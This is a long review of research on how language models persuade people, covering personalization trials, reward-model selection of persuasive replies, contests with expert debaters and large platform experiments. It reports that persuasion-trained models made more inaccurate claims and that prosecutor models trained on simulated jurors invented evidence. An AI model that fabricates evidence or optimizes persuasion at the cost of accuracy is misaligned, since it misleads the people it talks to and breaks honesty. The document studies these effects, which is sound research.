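In the most realistic test, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In one arm, a model tailored comments to personal details inferred from users' posting histories. This was also the least ethical test, because the users did not know they were in an experiment. After users and the forum's moderators protested in 2025, the researchers decided not to publish, so there is no published result on whether the tailored comments did better.

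### Teeny and Matz against Hackenburg and Margetts

In their 2024 letter, Teeny and Matz gave two reasons why Hackenburg and Margetts might have missed a benefit from personalization. One was that GPT-4 had barely personalized its messages. The other was that the trial used "simple sociodemographics" when it should have used "rich psychological characteristics", such as personality or moral values. As Yazan and colleagues summarize the argument, a message that appeals to someone's age or occupation isn't especially persuasive if that person doesn't care much about it.

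Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point in their reply. Participants had noticed the tailoring only slightly. Those who read a correctly tailored message were 4.3 points more likely than those who read an untailored one to say it would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. They called the second point "puzzling" because decades of research show that party, race, age and gender shape people's political attitudes and how they receive messages, and because real campaigns have these data but rarely have personality scores. They also pointed out that, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited, theirs was a large randomized experiment that measured attitude change directly.

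The reply is convincing about what campaigns can do but less so about whether demographic data should help. A person's party can predict what they think about immigration, but tailoring requires predicting which argument will persuade them, and party may not predict that. Democrats and Republicans have very different opinions, yet they responded similarly to the presidential ads that Coppock and colleagues tested. Teeny and Matz may therefore be right that demographic data are a poor guide to tailoring, but that doesn't show that psychological data are a good one. The gains measured in studies of personality-matched ads were small.

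### Why the trials disagree

So far, trials that gave the model more personal data have not found larger benefits, which suggests that thin data is not the main problem. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 six basic facts and got one of the most favorable estimates, while Argyle and colleagues supplied about a dozen and Jiang and colleagues a whole profile, and both found little benefit. In Hackenburg and Margetts's trial, each extra attribute added 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. Even if that trend were real, a message based on nine attributes would move people by about 5.4 points, compared with 6.2 for a message based on none.

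Physiological data might work better. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. When the chatbot secretly received these signals, people rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all conversations, including those held after participants learned about the sensors, opinions moved an extra 0.57 points toward the chatbot's position when it had the signals.

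Those are large effects, but 24 people is a very small sample. Also, when the researchers withheld the signals, they removed the instruction to judge the person's state and adapt to it, and that instruction might have helped even without the data. In a preliminary check, judges rarely saw emotional adaptation in replies written with only the instruction or only the data, and almost always saw it with both. This makes it more plausible that the data mattered, but the check didn't measure persuasion.

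None of these trials gave a model a record of which arguments had persuaded the same person before. A chatbot with a long memory could build such a record, and Kaptein and Eckles's shopping experiments suggest that the record might predict a person's reactions better than a questionnaire does.

Weak comparisons explain more of the disagreement. In Hackenburg and Margetts's trial, the message about NATO written without any personal data moved people by 8.37 points, compared with 5.62 for correctly tailored messages and 0.96 for wrongly tailored ones. The difference between the two tailored versions was significant, so a researcher who tested only those two could have reported that accurate data made GPT-4 almost six times as persuasive.

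Yazan and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier set of political experiments. The first three personalized the chatbot's answers for everyone it was meant to persuade, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. When a fourth experiment added a chatbot that did not personalize, the researchers found no significant difference between the two. An influential trial that used a chatbot to reduce belief in conspiracy theories also personalized every persuasive conversation, so it could not show how much personalization contributed.

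The estimates are much closer together among trials that compare the same model with and without personal data. Most are near zero or have wide margins of error that include zero, and a few are negative. A far larger study of 19 language models estimated that personalization adds 0.43 percentage points on average. Neither Hackenburg and Margetts nor Argyle and colleagues ran a trial large enough to detect a benefit of that size, so their results are compatible with it.

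Hackenburg and Margetts thought better models might eventually use personal data more skillfully, and described their result as a likely lower bound. Later trials don't yet show a clear improvement. Readers rated GPT-4.5's personalized charity posts no higher than its generic ones, and GPT-5.4 did worse with tailoring in the flood barrier trial. These trials differed in too many other ways to rule out progress, and Wei and colleagues were still using GPT-4 Turbo in late 2026.

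A more capable model would probably also write better generic messages, so the benefit of adding personal data need not grow with its abilities. Tappin and colleagues' system learned which ads worked on whom from people's measured reactions. A language model with only a profile has to guess, and intelligence alone may not make its guesses accurate, since even professional campaigners are poor at guessing what persuades.

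The topic clearly matters, as it did for Tappin and colleagues' targeted ads. Personal data made GPT-4's messages about digital privacy 1.65 points more persuasive and its messages about China 4.65 points less persuasive, in the same trial with the same prompts. Judging by the reported p-values, the gap between these results is more than three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

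Nobody has found a reliable way to tell in advance which topics suit tailoring. One idea is that it works best on weakly held opinions. In the debate trial, GPT-4 with personal data had a significant advantage over humans on topics where opinions were weak or moderate, but not where they were strong. But that comparison was with humans, not with GPT-4 without the data, and the smaller groups made each estimate less precise. In the flood barrier trial, where nobody could have had an opinion beforehand, tailoring alone backfired. To find out whether personal data would help on its issue, a campaign would have to test tailored messages against a good generic one on a large random sample.

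## What do language models gain from learning across many conversations?

A chatbot can adapt to one voter while it talks to them. Through population-scale experimentation, its developer can also compare thousands of conversations, find out which kinds of replies tend to change minds, and steer the chatbot toward them with everyone. One large study measured how much this approach and personal data each add to persuasion, using many of the same models and issues for both.

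### Both routes in one study

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three survey experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, collecting 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, talked with a language model, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The control group mostly chatted with a model about harmless topics such as dogs or office work.

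The researchers randomly assigned the model, the persuasion strategy in its prompt, and whether the model had personal data about the participant. In the later experiments, they also randomly assigned extra training in persuasion. The study covered 19 models and 707 political issues, so its averages depend much less on the choice of topic than those of Hackenburg and Margetts, who tested four issues.

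Some of the models came from the open Llama and Qwen families, which anyone can download and train further. The researchers gave all of these open models the same basic training in conversation. Others were frontier models, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which their developers had already trained extensively using undisclosed methods.

In the first experiment, the personal data consisted of the participant's initial rating and written explanation. The later experiments added nine facts, including age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

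### How the reward model works

The first experiment also supplied training data for the next two. It produced 56,283 conversations with a measured change of opinion, which the researchers used to build a reward model that scores possible replies by their predicted persuasiveness.

They first cut each conversation at every turn, so that a seven-turn conversation became seven examples of increasing length. They then trained a version of GPT-4o to read each partial conversation and predict how far the participant's opinion would move by the end. It also predicted the participant's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation for qualities such as empathy. The researchers added these tasks to stop this reward model from fitting accidental patterns in the opinion data.

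During a new conversation, the persuading model generated 12 candidate replies to each message, or 20 in the third experiment. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This process did not change the persuading model, so all of the improvement came from selecting among its replies. A campaign makes a similar selection when it tests ten ads and airs the best one, but here the reward model's predictions replaced the test.

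The earlier formula for picking a winner makes the gain at each turn proportional to *m*(*K*), which is 1.63 for 12 candidate replies and 1.87 for 20. The extra eight replies should therefore increase the gain by only about 15 percent. The gain depends much more on how good the scores are and how much the candidates differ.

The data were fairly cheap. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours, which would cost roughly $170,000 at the hourly rate Barnes assumed.

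The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, training the open models to imitate 9,270 conversations in which people had changed their minds more than their background and initial views predicted. This added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. A likely reason is the winner's curse. Each conversation had one participant, so a large shift may mean only that this person was easy to persuade that day. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, the reward model also learned from conversations that failed.

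### The gains side by side

The table shows how many percentage points each method added. The reward model's gains and the overall figures are Hackenburg and colleagues' own estimates. The other figures are averages of their separate results, weighted toward the more precise ones.

| Method | All models | Open models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | – | 2.32 | 0.63 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 | – | 2.72 |
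| Personal data | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The overall gain from personal data is probably real, with a 95 percent interval from 0.22 to 0.64 points. But it is small, since conversations without personal data moved people 8.5 points. No method of using the data added more than 1 point in any experiment.

On open models, the reward model added more than six times as much to persuasiveness as personal data did. On frontier models, the reward model added 0.63 points and personal data added 0.48, a difference well within the margin of error. This gap therefore comes mostly from the weaker models. Results for individual models show that the same is true of the abstract's claim that post-training raised persuasiveness by "as much as 51%".

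| Model | Effect without reward model | Effect with reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 | 12.7 | 1.0 |

The reward model's 51 percent gain was for the smallest model in the table, and it made that model about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. The figures for frontier models come from the third experiment. In the second experiment, the reward model did not make GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 more persuasive on average.

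Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that frontier models gained less because they write more consistent replies. If all 12 candidates make nearly the same argument, even a perfect reward model has little to choose from. They also think their method understates what a reward model could do, because all candidates at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. A reward model that could choose among strategies might do better.

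Selection also makes weaker use of the data than changing the model itself, which outsiders could not do with most frontier models. The two versions of GPT-4o in the table are thought to be the same size, but OpenAI trained them differently after the initial training on text. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive across all conditions of the third experiment. The researchers estimate that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points. Post-training can therefore matter a great deal at the frontier, but this comparison doesn't show that learning from many users caused the gain. OpenAI's methods are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, training on users' approval played a part.

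### Testing eight strategies

The prompts are a second test of population-scale experimentation, and this one worked on frontier models too. The researchers compared seven prompts with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The next table shows the results for each.

| Strategy in the prompt | Difference from the basic prompt |
|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 |
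| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 |
| Say that others agree | +0.04 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 |
| Ask about the person's views first, then argue | −1.53 |

Picking one of the eight prompts at random would improve on the basic prompt by about 0.3 points on average, so testing them and keeping the best adds about 2 points. The result was fairly stable, because the prompt to use facts did best in three of the study's four sets of conversations and came second to the debate prompt in the other.

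A campaign might have guessed the answer without a test, but many scholars would have recommended a different strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, according to some theories of political reasoning, facts persuade little and appeals to identity or values work better. The two worst strategies were also the most dependent on the individual. The last, deep canvassing, has worked well for human canvassers, but the researchers caution that it may suit people better than AI. Deep canvassing also uses turns for listening, and a conversation allows no more than ten.

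### More claims, more mistakes

The researchers think that successful models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers. In the third experiment, models made an average of 22 claims when told to use facts and 2 when told to listen first. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, the interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

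The number of claims explains the effect of the prompts better than the effect of the reward model. On open models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points by which it increased persuasion. The rate may be different for claims that a reward model has selected, but the reward model probably learned more than to favor long lists of facts. The number of claims explained 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasion across all conditions, and 75 percent among frontier models.

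Models that made more claims also tended to make a larger share of false ones. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, that share was 62 percent when it was prompted for facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. On open models, the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while imitating successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points.

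To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, the study used part of its data to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personal data would work best, then measured the effect of those combinations in the rest. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved people by an average of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, and 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate.

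False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material. If so, a persuader gains from the quantity of claims, and the errors are a side effect that an accuracy check could reduce.

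### Learning from simulated people

Other researchers replace human participants with simulated ones, which makes feedback almost free. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in 1,121 historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A larger Qwen model played the juror and stated the probability that it would convict. The prosecutors' reward depended almost entirely on how far that probability rose.

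With a juror who started at 10 percent, training increased the smaller prosecutor's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points. It also increased the number of invented pieces of evidence from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more facts when selling houses and giving nutrition advice. Some of this seems to have been error rather than deliberate deceit, because the trained models became worse at recognizing their own inventions when the researchers asked about them. Penalties for dishonest tactics, combined with guidance on honest ones and a few good examples, gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty.

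Invented evidence was associated with larger shifts in the simulated juror's belief, but telling Llama to make things up did not make it more persuasive to people. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a model trained on simulated listeners may learn tactics that work on them and not on humans. In a partly reassuring test, *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that a small Llama model trained against one simulated listener also became more persuasive to two others, made by different companies. It remained less persuasive than frontier models, and none of the listeners were people.

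Simulation also lets researchers reward individual turns. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) read a simulated listener's beliefs from its internal probabilities after each turn, so the persuader could learn which replies shifted those beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues, who used human participants, had only one change of opinion per conversation to learn from.

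### Voters in three countries

The 707 issues were mostly policy questions on which people may not have had firm views. Views of candidates in a national election are harder to change. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) had models argue for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 US presidential election. According to the published peer reviews of an earlier draft, the study had more than 2,000 participants and found shifts of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, with about a third of the effect remaining after a month. The study also covered a Massachusetts vote on legalizing psychedelics and elections in Canada and Poland.

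According to a Japanese press release from Nature Asia (2025), policy arguments that used facts and evidence worked better than those about the candidates' personal qualities. In all three countries, models that argued for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. In an accompanying commentary, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in models' knowledge and spread errors unevenly, even when the models are instructed to be truthful.

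The results agree with those of the 19-model study, but the two teams shared some members, according to Science Media Centre Spain, so the evidence is not fully independent. The results also provide less evidence about what causes persuasion. In the draft, politeness, factual arguments and personalized replies were all associated with larger shifts, but a referee objected that the researchers had observed these tactics rather than assigning them at random. For example, a model might have more chance to personalize its replies to people who say a lot, and those people might be easier to persuade anyway. Participants also knew that the AI would try to change their minds, according to Nature Asia's English press release.

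### Against expert persuaders

The trials that Clark described, in which AI beat human experts, are a stronger test of the role of information. For the political conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave every AI the prompt that had worked best in the 19-model study, which was to argue with facts and evidence. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

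AI moved people's views by about 13 points. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people moved them by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, achieved 8.3 points on issues they had chosen, after about eight hours of paid research. Professional canvassers achieved 6.9. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments clearly did better than the average AI.

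The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made 54 percent more factual claims. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters had originally written 54 words in about 95 seconds. In one condition, the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Because length and speed changed together, we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more. Participants' ratings suggest that the AI's lead came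 from the content of its replies. They thought the slower, briefer AI made weaker arguments and taught them less, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much.

The number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and the number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75 percent. Participants could barely detect errors, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

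Claude Opus 4.6 also beat canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had worked for. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

The effects on political views had mostly faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

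Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little persuasion, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A third possibility is that people differ in which argument persuades them, so a persuader who makes 37 claims is more likely than one who makes 12 to include an argument that works for each person. The persuader would then get some of the benefit of tailoring without knowing anything about the person.

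### Is a conversation already personalized?

As in the smaller trials, the 0.43-point estimate measures only what personal data add beyond what people reveal in conversation. Someone who opposes a new wind farm because of the noise will probably say so, and even a model without personal data can then address that concern. The reward model's gain has a similar problem. It scored replies based on the conversation so far, so some of the 2.32 points may come from choosing replies that suited the person.

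The comparison with static text limits how much the hidden adaptation to what people say could add. Some participants in the 19-model study read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. The researchers calculated that conversation was 2.9 points (41 percent) more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52 percent) more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Half of the messages and half of the conversations drew on personal data, so access to those data can't explain the difference. If the whole difference came from adapting to what people said, this adaptation would add more than the reward model added to open models, and the study's ranking of the two routes would be wrong.

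But a conversation also takes longer than a short message, holds people's attention and leaves room for many more claims. The expert trials suggest that this extra material matters a great deal. The AI with short, slow replies had 6.4 turns in which to respond to the person, almost exactly as many as the unrestricted AI, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive. Asking about the person's views first should have helped most if adaptation were the main advantage of conversation, but it was the worst of the eight prompted strategies.

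Other evidence casts doubt on the advantage of conversation itself. Argyle and colleagues found that a six-turn argument with GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the first experiment of the 19-model study, the advantage had shrunk to 0.2 points after a month (3.2 points for conversations with GPT-4o and 3.0 for static messages). The margin of error on that difference is nearly 2 points, so a modest lasting advantage remains possible.

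Adaptation probably accounts for only part of the benefit of conversation, but that part could easily be worth more than 0.43 points. The restricted AI was still quite persuasive, and nobody knows how much of its effect came from answering people's objections. To find out, researchers could let one group talk to a model and show another group the replies the model had written to someone else with the same initial opinion. Both groups would read equally long arguments, but only the first would get answers to what they had said.

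## What have experiments on millions of platform users shown?

Social media companies can run experiments on a scale that no survey firm could afford. They can randomly change what appears on millions of screens and record what people click, buy or post. Some experiments show part of the audience a different message or page design, which is the largest form of population-scale experimentation. Others turn off something that depends on personal data, such as the software that ranks posts for each user, to see what changes. Outside researchers have also run both kinds, with or without the platform's help.

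### A reminder to vote

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a voting reminder at the top of the feed for almost every adult in the country who opened the site. It linked to polling places, offered an "I Voted" button and showed how many people had clicked it. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that about 60 million users also saw pictures of up to six friends who had clicked the button. Another 611,000 got the reminder without these pictures, and 613,000 got no reminder. To find out who voted, the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

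Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw a reminder to vote that showed their friends than among those who saw no reminder. The reminder without friends had an estimated effect of 0.00 points. Facebook had designed one message for everybody and measured its average effect, but the part that seems to have worked, the friends shown, differed for each user. A campaign could not have copied it without knowing who each voter's friends were.

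The experiment had 61 million participants, but only about one in ten matched a voting record, which left roughly 63,000 people in the control group for turnout. Because that group was small, the estimate of the effect is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points.

Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports an effect of 0.24 points and explains how the team converts such effects into votes. They multiply the effect by the number of matched users who got the reminder, then divide by 0.4 because the voting records came from 13 states with about 40 percent of the country's registered voters. The table shows these steps for both elections, with rounded figures.

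| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on turnout | 0.39 points | 0.24 points |
| Matched users who got the reminder | 6.2 million | 14.5 million |
| Extra votes among them | 24,000 | 35,000 |
| Extra votes nationwide | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Further votes from close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

The 2012 reminder had a smaller effect per person but brought out more voters, because Facebook had more users by then. Multiplying a small effect by a huge audience also multiplies the error, so the 2010 interval runs from about 9,000 to 110,000 votes. The counts also rest on the assumption that the reminder had no effect on users whose details didn't match any voting record. If it had worked equally well on all 60 million people who saw it in 2010, it would have produced about 234,000 votes.

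The last row of the table comes from people who voted because a close friend had received the reminder. In 2010, each close friend who received it raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.22 percentage points, and the average user had about ten close friends. Ordinary Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting. The estimate for close friends was only slightly larger than chance might have produced, but the 2012 experiment also found that the reminder's effect spread between close friends.

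Jones and colleagues also tried to learn which part of the 2012 reminder worked. Some users were assigned to see only a banner at the top of the page, some only stories in their feed about friends who had voted, and 96 percent both. The estimated effects were 0.12 points for the banner and 0.10 for the stories, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Because Facebook had wanted nearly everyone to have the same experience on election day, the other groups were too small to separate the effects of the two parts, even with 15 million matched users.

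### Fewer cheerful posts

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from people's feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) ran this experiment on 689,003 users and reported it in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Software counted positive and negative words in what those users then wrote.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words per ten thousand. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, while the average 2018 campaign ad in Hewitt and colleagues' archive moved vote choice by about 0.05. Kramer and his coauthors argued that even an effect of 0.001 was not negligible on Facebook, where it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

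That total is harder to interpret than a number of votes. A person either votes or doesn't, so a small average effect on turnout means that a few people changed whether they voted. A small average effect on word choice could mean that a few people felt much worse, or that very many people changed their writing imperceptibly. The words people post are also an imperfect measure of their mood. Someone who sees less good news from friends has less to congratulate them on, and so may use fewer positive words without feeling any worse.

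The experiment became better known for the ethical questions it raised than for its results. Facebook treated users' acceptance of its data policy as consent. Verma, the editor of the journal that had published the study, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on research with human subjects. But he was concerned that the company might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

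### Eight months of ads against Trump

Political groups can also run very large field experiments by buying ads for some voters and withholding them from others. Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million on digital ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states in 2020. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared turnout among 1.7 million voters Acronym tried to reach with turnout among 288,000 it randomly left out. Acronym considered all of these voters persuadable. Facebook could match about 60 percent of the target group to accounts, and the average matched person received 754 ad impressions over eight months.

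The campaign changed average turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Small effects in opposite directions may have offset each other. Turnout rose by an estimated 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by an estimated 0.3 among those who leaned toward Trump. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant, and the estimated fall among Trump leaners was no larger than its standard error. The researchers had planned to compare registered Democrats with registered Republicans. After seeing data on early voting, they switched to predicted Trump support because party registration was missing for 72 percent of the sample.

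Even if the difference is real, it isn't evidence for personalizing the ads. Both movements helped Biden, and the experiment didn't compare one set of ads with another.

Even across millions of voters, the campaign's estimated effect on turnout was small. About a quarter of the 3.3 million voters whom Acronym tried to reach leaned toward Biden and another quarter toward Trump. Applying the two estimates to those groups gives about 3,500 extra Biden leaners at the polls and 2,600 fewer Trump leaners, or roughly $1,500 for each vote of difference. These figures leave out anyone who switched candidates, which could matter a great deal in a campaign meant to persuade. Aggarwal and colleagues could not measure switching because US voter files record whether people voted but not whom they chose.

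### Ad text that learns from clicks

Companies get faster feedback than campaigns do and have started using it to train language models. Meta, which owns Facebook, offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, describe how they trained the tool's model on past clicks.

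Advertisers had long tested several texts for the same ad while keeping the picture and target audience fixed. The researchers collected pairs of these texts, marked the one that got more clicks per view, and used the pairs to train a reward model that scored ad text. They then had a small version of Meta's Llama 2 write ads and used the reward model's scores to train it to write higher-scoring text. The 19-model persuasion study had used its reward model only to select among another model's replies, not to train the model that wrote them.

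Meta tested the resulting model, AdLlama, against one it had trained to imitate well-written examples. For ten weeks in early 2024, it randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers one model or the other. Advertisers with AdLlama got clicks on about 3.3 percent of views, compared with 3.1 percent for the others, a relative increase of 6.7 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that increase is wide, from under 1 percent to about 13 percent.

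The training used the average response of thousands of people to each text and didn't require a profile of any of them. This makes AdLlama one of the clearest field tests of population-scale experimentation with a language model. Part of the gain may have come from the number of ads rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 percent more versions of their ads, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from, and that system favors the versions that perform best. The researchers trained the model only once, on old data, and think repeated rounds with fresh results could improve it further.

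### Switching personal ranking off and on

A platform's feed usually shows each user the posts its software predicts they will want to see. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first. Switching a random group of users to a chronological feed therefore removes most of the personalization, although users still choose which accounts to follow.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared chronological feeds with the platforms' usual algorithmic feeds around the 2020 US presidential election. The experiment covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October through December, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), Princeton's school of public affairs. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy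 sources, while Facebook users saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

The researchers had expected different results. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists their predictions, including that people who switched to the chronological feed would be less polarized, know less about the campaign and participate less in politics. Participants volunteered through invitations at the top of their feeds, so they may have differed from ordinary users.

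A later experiment on X suggests why switching off a ranking system may reveal little about its influence. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 US users to stay on either the personalized or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They ran the experiment without X's cooperation, since the site let users choose their feed. About three-quarters of the participants had been using the personalized feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study switches in both directions.

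Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching to the personalized one made political views more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Their engagement with X rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching from the personalized feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on political views. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

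Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to what people did while the personalized feed was on. The feed showed them more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news media, and some started following conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after switching the personalized feed off, so its influence could persist. If the same thing happens on Facebook, the chronological feeds in the 2020 experiment may still have reflected years of influence from the personalized feed.

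Another explanation is that the kind of people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study might react more strongly to a personalized one than those who had kept the default. The result for switching the personalized feed on also comes from only 1,206 people. Still, random assignment within this group makes the result good evidence that a feed can change some political views in a few weeks.

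The X experiment is weaker evidence that fitting posts to individuals changed users' political views. X's algorithm promoted conservative content overall, and average opinion moved in a conservative direction. A feed that showed everyone the same conservative posts might have had a similar effect. To separate the effect of personalization from that of political slant, an experiment would need to compare a personalized feed with a general one that had the same political balance.

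### Removing political ads

Another experiment from the 2020 election removed political ads without changing how ordinary posts were ranked. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and hid political ads from randomly chosen participants for the last six weeks before the vote. They found no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge, polarization or campaign donations, overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately.

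This doesn't rule out effects large enough to interest a campaign, since even a tiny effect can be worth buying if the ads are cheap enough. According to a Cato Institute research brief on the experiment, an extra $1,000 of ads yielded at most 30 net votes, counting both new voters and people who switched sides. Earlier research estimated that television ads yield about 6 votes per $1,000. These ads could therefore have been several times more cost-effective than television.

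The experiment measured the combined effect of the ads and their targeting. It did not compare targeted ads with the same ads shown to random users, so it can't isolate the contribution of the personal data. Most presidential ads in 2020 went to the parties' own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money. Ads aimed at undecided voters might have had different effects.

### What sellers see and campaigns don't

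The platform evidence for personalization is strongest when the goal is to hold people's attention or sell them something. Users spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when their feeds weren't personally ranked, and the personality-matched ads on Facebook got more clicks and purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones. A shop can measure what its customer data are worth by using the data to target ads at one random group, advertising to another without using the data, and comparing sales.

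Even sellers have to balance how much an outcome matters against how often they see it. Advertisers care more about purchases than clicks, but Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama on clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. Suppose an advertiser wants an 80 percent chance of detecting that one text gets 10 percent more responses than another. This takes about 50,000 views of each text at a click rate of 3.1 percent, but about 1.6 million if only one view in a thousand leads to a purchase. A large platform can collect that many views and learns about each purchase soon after it happens.

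Rand told MIT News that campaigns lack this kind of feedback. Election officials may publish who voted, weeks later, but ballots are secret. This is why the largest experiments on Facebook users measured turnout rather than choice of candidate. A campaign can survey some of the people who saw its ads, but usually too few to guide its targeting. Campaigns do see donations immediately, which may be one reason so many of the 2020 ads asked for money.

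A campaign could train its targeting on clicks instead, but clicks can be a poor guide to other outcomes. In the 2010 voting experiment, adding friends' pictures to the reminder raised clicks on the "I Voted" button by 2.08 percentage points but voting by only 0.39. Ordinary Facebook friends influenced whether people clicked the button but had no detectable influence on whether they voted. A system that used those clicks to decide whose picture to show would therefore have overestimated ordinary friends' effect on voting.

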